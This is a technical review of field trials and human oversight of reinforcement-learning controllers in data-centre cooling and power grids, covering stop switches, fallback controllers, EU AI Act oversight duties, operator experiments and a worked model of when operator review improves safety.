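The networks' horizon was too short for them to decide when to turn off a chiller. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required knowing that the others would suffice for that long. The researchers used hand-written rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, to make this decision.

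A learned controller that compensates for a faulty sensor can break a temperature limit once the sensor is corrected. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor used to check the 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, above the limit, until the networks adapted. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was already above the limit.

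### Who could stop the building controller

The old rules ran both plants by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant ignored them until an operator of the building-management system flipped a switch. From then on, control could return to the old rules in several ways:

- BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount.
- It produced no action, because of a software fault or conflicting limits.
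- The developers or the building-management provider became uncomfortable with its recommendations and switched it off.

After a manual stop, only Trane could switch BCOOLER on again. Restricting restarts more tightly than stops makes sense because an unwise restart could damage equipment, while an unnecessary stop wastes only a little energy. The building-management system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment. After such a change, the learning algorithm needs a record of the action the plant received, as it does with overrides during training.

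The experiment lasted about three months at each site. BCOOLER and Trane's old rules ran on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand, excluding the two hours after each handover. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These results are stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance. Trane's rules had also been tuned beforehand, which made them harder to outperform.

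BCOOLER kept within the 24 predicted limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. The trial suggests that it saved energy without making safety noticeably worse, but not that it made the plants safer. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when a cooling failure would matter most, and the trials ran mainly between the warm and cool seasons.

Unlike most of the operators in the training experiments, the operators in this trial were real people, who wrote the limits and controlled the switch. Luo and colleagues mention that the plant sometimes switched away from BCOOLER, but they don't report how often this happened, or how often a person rather than an automatic rule was responsible. They also didn't have time to test the controller with particular safeguards removed, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

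### A few cooling units at a time in a working data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. The servers ran a video-sharing website. The controller set the fan speed and cold-water valve of each air-cooling unit every five minutes. Before the test, each unit had its own PID controller, a standard device that adjusts a setting according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

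The policy learned offline from 15 to 20 months of recorded operation. After tests on recorded data, the data centre's operators let it control four units in each room. Once that had worked, they let it control six, and finally all 10 or 11. In the early stages, the other units stayed under PID control and could make up for some of the policy's mistakes. Handing over equipment in stages limits the damage from a bad command even if nobody notices it.

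Safety entered the policy as part of the reward. For each temperature sensor in the aisles where cold air reaches the servers, training subtracted a penalty proportional to

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\big),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the limit. The expression is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The penalty therefore starts to grow before the limit, which encourages some caution. Unlike BCOOLER's filter, however, it does not remove an action that is predicted to overheat the room. A large enough energy saving could still outweigh it.

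The final command was the average of the policy's latest output and the previous four. This prevents sudden jumps, but it also delays large changes. If the policy calls for full cooling, only a fifth of the change takes effect at once, and the rest arrives over the next 20 minutes. In the temperature example above, the limit would be ten minutes away. Smoothing is harmless in normal operation, but an emergency command should bypass it.

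In more than 2,000 hours of tests in 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the safety or operating limits, and energy efficiency improved by 14–21%. If the hours are treated as 83 independent days, violations could still occur on up to about 3.5% of days, at 95% confidence. For many of those hours, the policy controlled only some of the units. The main comparison includes only about 79 hours with all units under the policy, both rooms combined.

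The 14–21% saving applies only to the air-cooling units, not to all cooling energy. In the first room, these units drew about 25 kW on average, so the saving was around 4 or 5 kW, compared with a server load of about 550 kW. The percentages exclude chillers, pumps and cooling towers elsewhere, although the researchers checked that pump speed and water temperature stayed steady when the policy took over. Much of the saving comes from slower fans. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so running a fan 10% slower cuts its power by 27%.

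The baseline is weaker than in the building trials. The PID measurements came from two days in May, while the policy ran all the units for a few days between 30 October and 12 November. In a longer comparison, four units in one room ran under the policy for 14 days and then under PID control for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server demand, and both controllers kept the cold air below 25°C.

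The researchers compared riskier alternatives on a separate testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where two other reinforcement-learning algorithms often exceeded the temperature limit. Nobody would have allowed those runs in a production server room, so the staged handover could not have produced this evidence.

More recent evidence from working plants is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a review from September 2026, concludes that deployments have not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

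### What a fallback controller must be ready for

Stopping a learned controller helps only if something else can run the plant from that moment. In Luo's trials, the old rules ran every other day, so staff knew the rules still worked. In a permanent installation, the fallback might go unused for months while equipment and sensors change. Scheduled days under conventional control would test the fallback and provide a fair comparison of energy use.

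The transfer to the fallback also needs care, because a PID controller left running in the background accumulates an error it cannot correct. Suppose its target is 22°C and the learned controller holds the room at 22.5°C, within the allowed limits. After six hours of five-minute steps, the accumulated error is 72 × 0.5 = 36. If each unit of accumulated error adds one percentage point to fan speed, the fans jump by 36 points when the PID controller takes over. Gamble and Gao don't explain how Google achieves a smooth transfer, but the standard remedy is to set the accumulated error so that the fallback's first command equals the learned controller's last one.

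Savings can also use up the time that a fallback needs. In the earlier example, air at 23°C took about ten minutes to reach the limit. If the learned controller saved energy by letting the room run at 24°C, the same failure would take only

$$30\times\ln\frac{30-24}{30-25}\approx 5.5\text{ minutes}.$$

BCOOLER sometimes chose the warmest water the limit allowed. In a two-day comparison, however, Zhan's policy kept the cold air slightly cooler than PID control had. Reports of energy savings should therefore state how close the plant ran to its limits, even if it never crossed them.

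A learned controller that rewires substations is harder to replace, because most grids have no conventional automatic controller for that job. In de Jong and colleagues' simulations, leaving the grid as it was failed on more than half of the days with random outages. Handing over to a slower controller that simulated many actions worked much better. In a control room, the fallback would usually be the operator, who would then have to understand an unfamiliar grid arrangement during an emergency.

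### A ranked list for grid operators

A system that recommends actions suits grids better than one that controls them directly. The controller searches for useful actions, a simulator calculates what each would do to the grid in its current state, and the operator sees a short ranked list. The operator can simulate an option further, choose one or reject them all, and nothing changes on the network until the operator acts.

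The ranking has to include more than the present overload. Suppose a line is at 108% of its limit and the software offers these options, with made-up numbers:

| Option | Highest loading afterwards | Highest loading if the worst further outage follows |
|---|---|---|
| A: rewire one substation | 84% | 121% |
| B: rewire two substations | 91% | 97% |
| C: change the output of two power stations | 95% | 99% |
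| Do nothing | 108% | 139% |

A list ranked by present loading puts option A first, although one more outage would then overload the grid badly. Option B is better under the usual rule that the grid must survive the loss of any one element. The operator may still choose option C, which costs money, after learning by phone that a crew is working at one of the substations involved in B. The ranking can't take the crew into account unless someone has entered that information. The list should also show how the options perform over the coming hours, because operators' existing tools mostly assess a single moment.

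A list of suggestions can be useful even when the policy that produces it is mediocre. If each of five suggestions had an independent 60% chance of being acceptable, at least one would be acceptable about 99% of the time. The real figure would be lower because suggestions from one policy tend to share its mistakes, and several may be nearly identical. A good suggestion helps only if the operator recognises it, and that needs to be tested with people.

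Simulating every option catches many bad ones, but the check is not independent if the same grid model produced the ranking. If the model has the wrong limit for a transformer, the same error will affect every option. Speed is less of a problem, since Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller usually needed less than a second for its search and operators usually have minutes. Operators would spend most of that time reading, judging and telephoning.

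It is hard to tell from published evidence how many control rooms use learned recommendations in 2026. According to Anderson and colleagues, transmission operators still carried out most control actions themselves in 2024. AI4REALNET presented its grid assistant in 2026, but this does not show that operators use it during ordinary shifts. De Jong's, Zetto's and Krame Kadurha's controllers all ran in simulators. The best-documented practice is therefore still for operators to combine conventional analysis software with their own judgement.

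### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these arrangements for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, such systems include AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under *Article 14* of the Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act's introductory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits it cannot override, and that overseers need the competence, training and authority for the job.

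BCOOLER's switch and fixed limits are close to what these provisions describe. The "safe state" is less straightforward for cooling than for a machine tool, which can simply stop. Servers keep producing heat after the cooling software halts, so the safe state has to include a working fallback controller. Article 14 sets no time limit for an override to take effect. Unless the duty to halt in a safe state is read strictly, a stop button would satisfy the article's wording even on a feeder where voltages can do damage before anyone reaches the button.

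Many learned controllers may fall outside these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Under its introductory text, systems meant solely to optimise performance, efficiency or automation do not count as having a safety function. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the category as narrow, with several conditions that a system must meet.

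The Commission gives the example of a high-risk AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A controller that only saves cooling energy has a different purpose, but it could still be high-risk if its failure endangered people or property. An independent fallback and local limits would make such danger less likely. The case for classifying a controller as a safety component is much stronger if it keeps grid voltages within safe limits.

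The duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation moved the date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems of a type lawfully on the market or in service before then need not meet the duties until their design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this grace period does not make clear whether retraining a system's networks, as BCOOLER did every day, counts as a change of design.

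## Tests with real operators and what simulated operators leave out

A stop button or an approval step makes a plant safer only if the person using it notices a bad action and chooses a better one. Experiments with simulated operators assume the operator does both. Some researchers have tested learned controllers with real people, but two of the most detailed experiments used students and volunteers rather than control-room staff.

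### Students in a simulated chemical plant

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Ammar Abbas and colleagues tested whether a learned adviser helps people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 47 participants were chemical engineering graduate students with some knowledge of process control. All had alarms and step-by-step procedures on screen. About half also had a suggestion box, which named the likely cause of a predicted failure even before the alarm and gave a shortened procedure.

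Two programs produced this advice. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning for that fault calculated an exact setting, such as how far to open a nitrogen valve. In Abbas and colleagues' design, the screen shows the exact setting if it lies inside the range the probabilistic model recommends, and otherwise shows only the range. The participant made every adjustment by hand.

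The students with the suggestion box reacted sooner, recovered from faults faster, kept closer to the operating manual, had fewer alarms to deal with and reported a lower workload. But the outcomes for the plant, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. These results are much stronger evidence that advice speeds up the work than that it makes the plant safer.

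The advised group also scored lower on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness rose, but in their results and discussion they describe a fall. Within the advised group, however, students who followed the advice more closely tended to have better awareness, perhaps because more capable students managed both.

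The advice helped less when a second critical alarm arrived. The advised students became less accurate and reported a higher workload. In this scenario the recommended cooling setting kept swinging up and down, so following it meant making constant, abrupt changes while dealing with the other alarms, which is harder for a person than for a program.

The experiment has two limits that matter for safety. The significant results that Abbas and colleagues list are correlations between measures, such as faster recovery and fewer alarms, not differences between the two groups. They also treated the policy's suggestions as optimal throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether students would have noticed bad advice. A 2012 test that they cite, by Hsieh and colleagues, also used students. A support system for identifying faults in a nuclear plant cut the errors and decision time of 32 graduate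 students by 25% each.

### Volunteers who corrected drones

Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, studied corrections during training. In their two-dimensional simulator, five friendly drones try to stop an enemy drone before it reaches an airport's restricted zone. At each step the policy turns each drone one way or the other. A person can take over any drone by clicking points on a map for it to fly to.

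Thirty people agreed to take part and 11 finished, 80% of whom had no experience of drones or defence. They first controlled all five drones themselves. Later they watched a trained agent (the learned controller) fly the drones and stepped in when they thought it necessary. The researchers kept 500 winning runs of each kind and put them in the replay buffers of new agents, which trained on them alongside their own experience.

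In the harder of two scenarios, people who controlled the drones themselves won 64% of the time. An agent that learned without help needed at least 3,500 training runs to win 80% of the time, while an agent given the corrected runs passed 80% after about 1,000. The corrected runs also helped more than the same number of runs by people alone or by a trained agent alone, which helped about equally. The corrected runs covered more of the airspace than either of the others, and Islam and colleagues suggest that this variety explains the difference.

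This is decent evidence that corrections by people, even inexperienced ones, can speed up learning, but it doesn't show that they made learning safer, because the measure was the share of wins and every mistake happened in a simulator. Only winning runs entered the buffers, so the agents never learned from corrections that failed. A control room could filter its records in the same way, but the failed corrections would still have real consequences.

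Islam and colleagues also conclude that people and agents together outperform either alone. They give success rates for people, for agents and for agents trained on corrected runs, but none for a person and an agent defending the airport together. Their evidence about the live team is a questionnaire. Participants rated their performance higher, and their mental effort and frustration lower, when correcting the agent than when flying all the drones. Everyone did the correcting second, so practice may explain part of the difference. The trained agent was also doing most of the flying, and it had already won about 85% of its runs in earlier tests.

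### Tests with professionals

Air traffic control is ahead of power grids in testing with professionals. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (2026) describes ASTRA, a system that forecasts complicated traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes changes to an aircraft's altitude, speed or route. Flow managers, air traffic controllers and their supervisors worked with it in real-time simulations. ASTRA's solutions reduced the air traffic controllers' workload and increased capacity and safety. People have time to think about a suggestion made that far ahead, so the result is more relevant to preparing a grid for a planned outage than to stopping a sudden overvoltage.

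In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, a British group that includes the air traffic service NATS has expert instructors assess AI agents on simulator tests that a regulator has certified for trainee air traffic controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which qualified staff can watch an agent, inspect its plans if it supplies them, take over individual aircraft and replay the run. Researchers can use these tools to compare a person, an agent and the two together on the same traffic.

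The transmission operator TenneT already uses an AI-based advisory tool, GridOptions, in its control room to help staff relieve overloaded lines (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*). According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the tool uses an optimisation method that searches for several good but different solutions, so experience with it is evidence about advice in general and only indirectly about reinforcement learning. Viebahn and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool's user experience, which can show whether operators find it usable but not whether they prevent more overloads with it.

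The European project AI4REALNET has planned tests for grids, railways and air traffic. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report in the EU's CORDIS research database, covers the work up to September 2025. By then the project had chosen 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, and had written procedures for measuring workload and trust. The report gives no results from operators. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, says the project planned to integrate its software components at RTE in April 2026. The project runs until March 2027, so trial results could still appear.

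Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators regarded automation as essential because a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from earlier experience with outdated systems and too many tools. Fifteen questionnaires can identify concerns worth testing, but they can't show how common those concerns are or whether automation would make these operators' work safer.

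### How supervision gets worse

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising an automatic system is often harder than it looks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who mainly have to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. People are poor at watching for trouble, and automation gradually makes them worse at taking over.

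Operators can start to lose situational awareness when they have little to do but watch. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a cooling unit slowly loses capacity, the controller may compensate by running the fans faster. The room temperature stays at 23°C for days, and the operator sees a change only when the fans reach full speed and the controller can no longer compensate. A display of fan speed would have revealed the problem earlier.

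Overreliance means accepting a system's output without enough checking. It can develop for good reasons, since an operator who checks 500 suggestions and finds them all sound has learned that checking is mostly wasted effort, and so gives the next one only a quick glance. Abbas's heat maps of where participants looked show that the students who received suggestions looked at the suggestion box more than at the procedures. Students with the least industry experience tended to rely on the suggestions, and those with more experience on the procedures. This is worrying if a utility plans to give such tools to its newest staff, who are also the least able to recognise a bad suggestion.

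One possible remedy is to show the operator evidence for and against a range of options, as GridOptions does, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both overreliance and the habit of dismissing good advice. The idea is sensible because the operator has to compare the options before choosing. But comparing them takes time, and in an emergency the operator may just take the first one on the list.

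When a line trips, the operator may face dozens of alarms, phone calls from field crews and approval requests from a learned controller. A tool that saves effort in quiet periods can then add to the overload, as it did for Abbas's students in the second alarm scenario. When following the advice has become impractical, the researchers see two options, letting the system act automatically or having people handle the fault manually. They would still require the operator to confirm any automatic action, so the overloaded person would still have a decision to make.

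Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from the plant's records when a participant was about to fail, and they report 95.8% accuracy in the second alarm scenario. They identified which of the model's hidden states corresponded to failure by comparing its output with the participants who had failed, so the accuracy needs to be confirmed with new participants. If it holds up, a supervisor could use the predictions to get help to an operator in difficulty, though operators may reasonably object to a system that reports on them.

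Operators lose skill more slowly, so the loss is easy to miss in an experiment. Suppose an operator used to rearrange a substation 100 times a year and a controller now handles all but the two hardest cases. The operator gets 2% of the former practice but needs more skill, because only the hard cases are left. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. Bainbridge also noted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

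No experiment described above lasted long enough to measure whether operators' skills fade. Abbas's scenarios took 15 to 18 minutes each, and Islam's participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on each round. To measure this, researchers would need to test operators before the controller is introduced, then test the same operators without it after they have worked with it for a year or two.

### When an operator makes a good controller less safe

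An operator prevents some unsafe actions and causes others, so whether supervision helps depends on how good the controller already is. Let $p$ be the share of steps in which the controller proposes an unsafe action, $c$ the share of those that the operator catches, $f$ the share of safe proposals that the operator overrides anyway, and $h$ the share of those needless overrides that turn out to be harmful. If every caught action gets a safe replacement, the share of steps with an unsafe outcome is

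$$U=p(1-c)+(1-p)\,f\,h .$$

The first term counts the unsafe proposals that the operator misses, and the second counts the harm from needless overrides.

To take made-up numbers, suppose the controller proposes an unsafe action 1% of the time. The operator catches 90% of these, but also overrides 2% of safe proposals, and a tenth of those overrides are harmful. Then

$$U=0.01\times0.1+0.99\times0.02\times0.1\approx0.003,$$

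so unsafe outcomes fall from 1% to about 0.3%. Now replace the controller with one that errs only 0.1% of the time and keep the same operator:

$$U=0.001\times0.1+0.999\times0.02\times0.1\approx0.0021 .$$

Unsafe outcomes rise from 0.1% to about 0.21%. With a decision every five minutes, the operator would prevent about two unsafe outcomes a day at the first plant and add about one every three days at the second.

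The operator improves safety only if the unsafe actions caught outnumber the harmful overrides:

$$p\,c>(1-p)\,f\,h,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{f h}{c+f h}.$$

With these numbers, the controller's break-even error rate is 0.002/0.902, or about 0.22%. If the controller errs 0.1% of the time, even an operator who caught every unsafe proposal would do more harm than good, because needless overrides cause unsafe outcomes in 0.2% of steps. To improve safety, the operator would have to override fewer than 0.9% of safe proposals instead of 2%, or make those overrides less harmful.

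The catch rate $c$ is also easy to overestimate. It has to be the share of unsafe proposals that the operator catches in situations where the controller goes wrong, and those situations may mislead the operator too. If a voltage sensor reads too low, for example, both the controller and the operator may act as if there is room to raise the voltage. The table shows what happens if the operator catches fewer of the controller's errors and everything else stays the same.

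| Controller's unsafe proposals | No operator | Operator catches 90% | Operator catches 50% | Operator catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.30% | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.25% | 0.29% |

With the worse controller, the operator has to catch about 20% to break even, so an operator who catches only 10% makes even that controller less safe. But the catch rate can also be highest where it matters most, for example if the controller mostly fails because it doesn't know about a crew on the line and the operator has just spoken to that crew. An operator who has information the controller lacks is therefore more valuable than one who reads the same screen more carefully.

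This calculation counts all unsafe outcomes equally, which may understate the operator's value. An operator who reliably prevents blackouts may improve safety overall even if they cause many brief voltage violations. If a missed controller error does ten times as much damage as a harmful override, the break-even point falls to about 0.022%, and the operator would improve safety even with the better controller.

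Another way to reduce the harm from needless overrides is to show the operator fewer proposals. Suppose a simulation flags 5% of all proposals, including 95% of the unsafe ones, and the operator reviews only those. With the better controller and otherwise the same numbers, unsafe outcomes would fall to about 0.024%, a quarter of the rate for the controller alone. But a flag may make the operator more likely to intervene. If the operator overrode 20% of the safe proposals that were flagged, unsafe outcomes would rise to about 0.11%, eliminating the benefit.

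### What a simulated operator leaves out

In most of the training experiments, $c$ is close to 1 by design, and $f$ and $h$ play almost no role. In HI-LSAC, for example, the "human" is a program that checks every action against the same grid model that runs the experiment. People differ from such a program in several ways that affect both the learned policy and the live system.

The first difference between simulated and real operators is delay. A simulated operator can replace an action before it reaches the network, but a person needs time to notice, decide and act, and by then the state has changed. If a voltage was 0.94 times nominal when the operator began to react and has recovered to 0.96 by the time a capacitor switches on, the correction may push it too high. The training data would then pair the operator's action with the voltage of 0.96, although the operator was responding to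 0.94. Abbas and colleagues recommend giving the learned controller the operator's delay as an input, so that its suggestions still make sense when someone carries them out.

Operators also get tired. An operator who catches 90% of errors on average might catch 97% early in a night shift and 75% near the end, and the average would not show that the last hours are more dangerous. A designer could make the simulated operator's catch rate fall during the shift, but would need measurements from long shifts to know how fast.

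Operators disagree with one another. Suppose one would discharge a battery at 50 kW and leave a capacitor off, while another would charge the battery at 50 kW and switch the capacitor on. Either plan might work. A policy trained to minimise the squared distance to both operators' commands would learn to leave the battery idle, which is the average of the two commands but which neither operator recommended. Tests with a simulated operator that follows fixed rules don't expose this problem because the program gives the same answer every time.

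Wrong mental models are harder to reproduce in a simulated operator than random mistakes. An operator who believes a certain transformer can carry 100 MW when its limit is 90 MW will make the same error in every correction that involves it. If single corrections are randomly off by 10 MW in either direction, the average of 100 independent ones is typically off by only about 1 MW. But if the operator is always 10 MW too high, the average stays 10 MW too high however many corrections the policy is trained on. Testing an algorithm with random noise added to the simulated operator's actions can therefore make it look more robust than it is.

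Operators also need an accurate understanding of the controller. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that operators must learn an assistant's capabilities and limits, as well as the system, their own weaknesses and how their decisions affect coworkers. An operator who knows that the controller looks only ten minutes ahead will watch for problems that develop slowly. If an update extended the look-ahead to an hour but made the controller less reliable for sudden faults, an operator who kept the same habit would be watching for the wrong problems.

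Simulated operators lack human strengths as well as human faults. They do not call a field crew, recognise the sound of a failing transformer or ask a colleague for a second opinion. Tests that use them may therefore underestimate how well people perform in unusual situations, even if they overestimate it in routine ones.

Researchers can make simulated operators more realistic by fitting them to records of people. Abbas and colleagues cite Balaji and colleagues (2023), who built a "human digital twin" from a model of cognition and eye-tracking data. In a task with 11 participants, the twin generally behaved as the people did and found the cause of the fault. Abbas and colleagues hope to use such a twin in place of participants in later experiments. It would be an inexpensive way to test whether an algorithm copes with slow or inconsistent corrections. However, its behaviour in an emergency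 unlike those in the records would be a guess, and safety testers most need to know what people do in such emergencies.

### What a fair test would include

A fair test runs the same scenarios with the controller alone, the operator alone with the usual tools, and the two together. Comparing the team with the controller alone shows whether the operator adds anything. The operator-alone condition is also needed, because a team that does better than the controller might still do worse than the control room did before the controller was installed. Islam and colleagues measured the controller alone and the operator alone but gave no success rate for the two together. Abbas and colleagues compared people with and without advice but assumed that the policy alone was optimal.

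The test should measure what happens to the plant, such as operating limits exceeded and customers disconnected, because speed, workload and trust can improve while safety stays the same. Half the operators should start with the controller and half without it, so that practice does not favour one condition. Some of the controller's proposals should be wrong, including a few when the operator's own instruments are misleading. The participants should be qualified operators, and at least some sessions should last a full shift.

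Rare events are the most difficult part. To measure a catch rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, a test needs roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.9\times0.1}{0.05^2}\approx138$$

unsafe proposals. A controller that errs once in 1,000 decisions and acts every five minutes would produce about one in every seven 12-hour shifts. Waiting for 138 of them would take some 960 shifts, so the researchers have to stage them.

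They can then weight the results by how often each kind of situation occurs in practice. Suppose a team of operator and controller fails in 20% of staged emergencies and in 0.01% of ordinary steps, and one real step in 1,000 is an emergency. The overall failure rate is

$$0.001\times0.2+0.999\times0.0001\approx0.0003,$$

or 0.03%, and two thirds of it comes from the emergencies. A test that contained only ordinary days would have missed most of the risk.

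Staging frequent bad proposals teaches operators to expect them, and weighting doesn't remove this effect. An operator who sees a bad proposal every ten minutes will probably catch a larger share of them than one who has seen none for a week. Some sessions should therefore contain a single bad proposal after many uneventful hours, or none at all. Each of these sessions takes a whole shift to test at most one decision, but they come closest to the conditions under which an operator would have to catch a real error.
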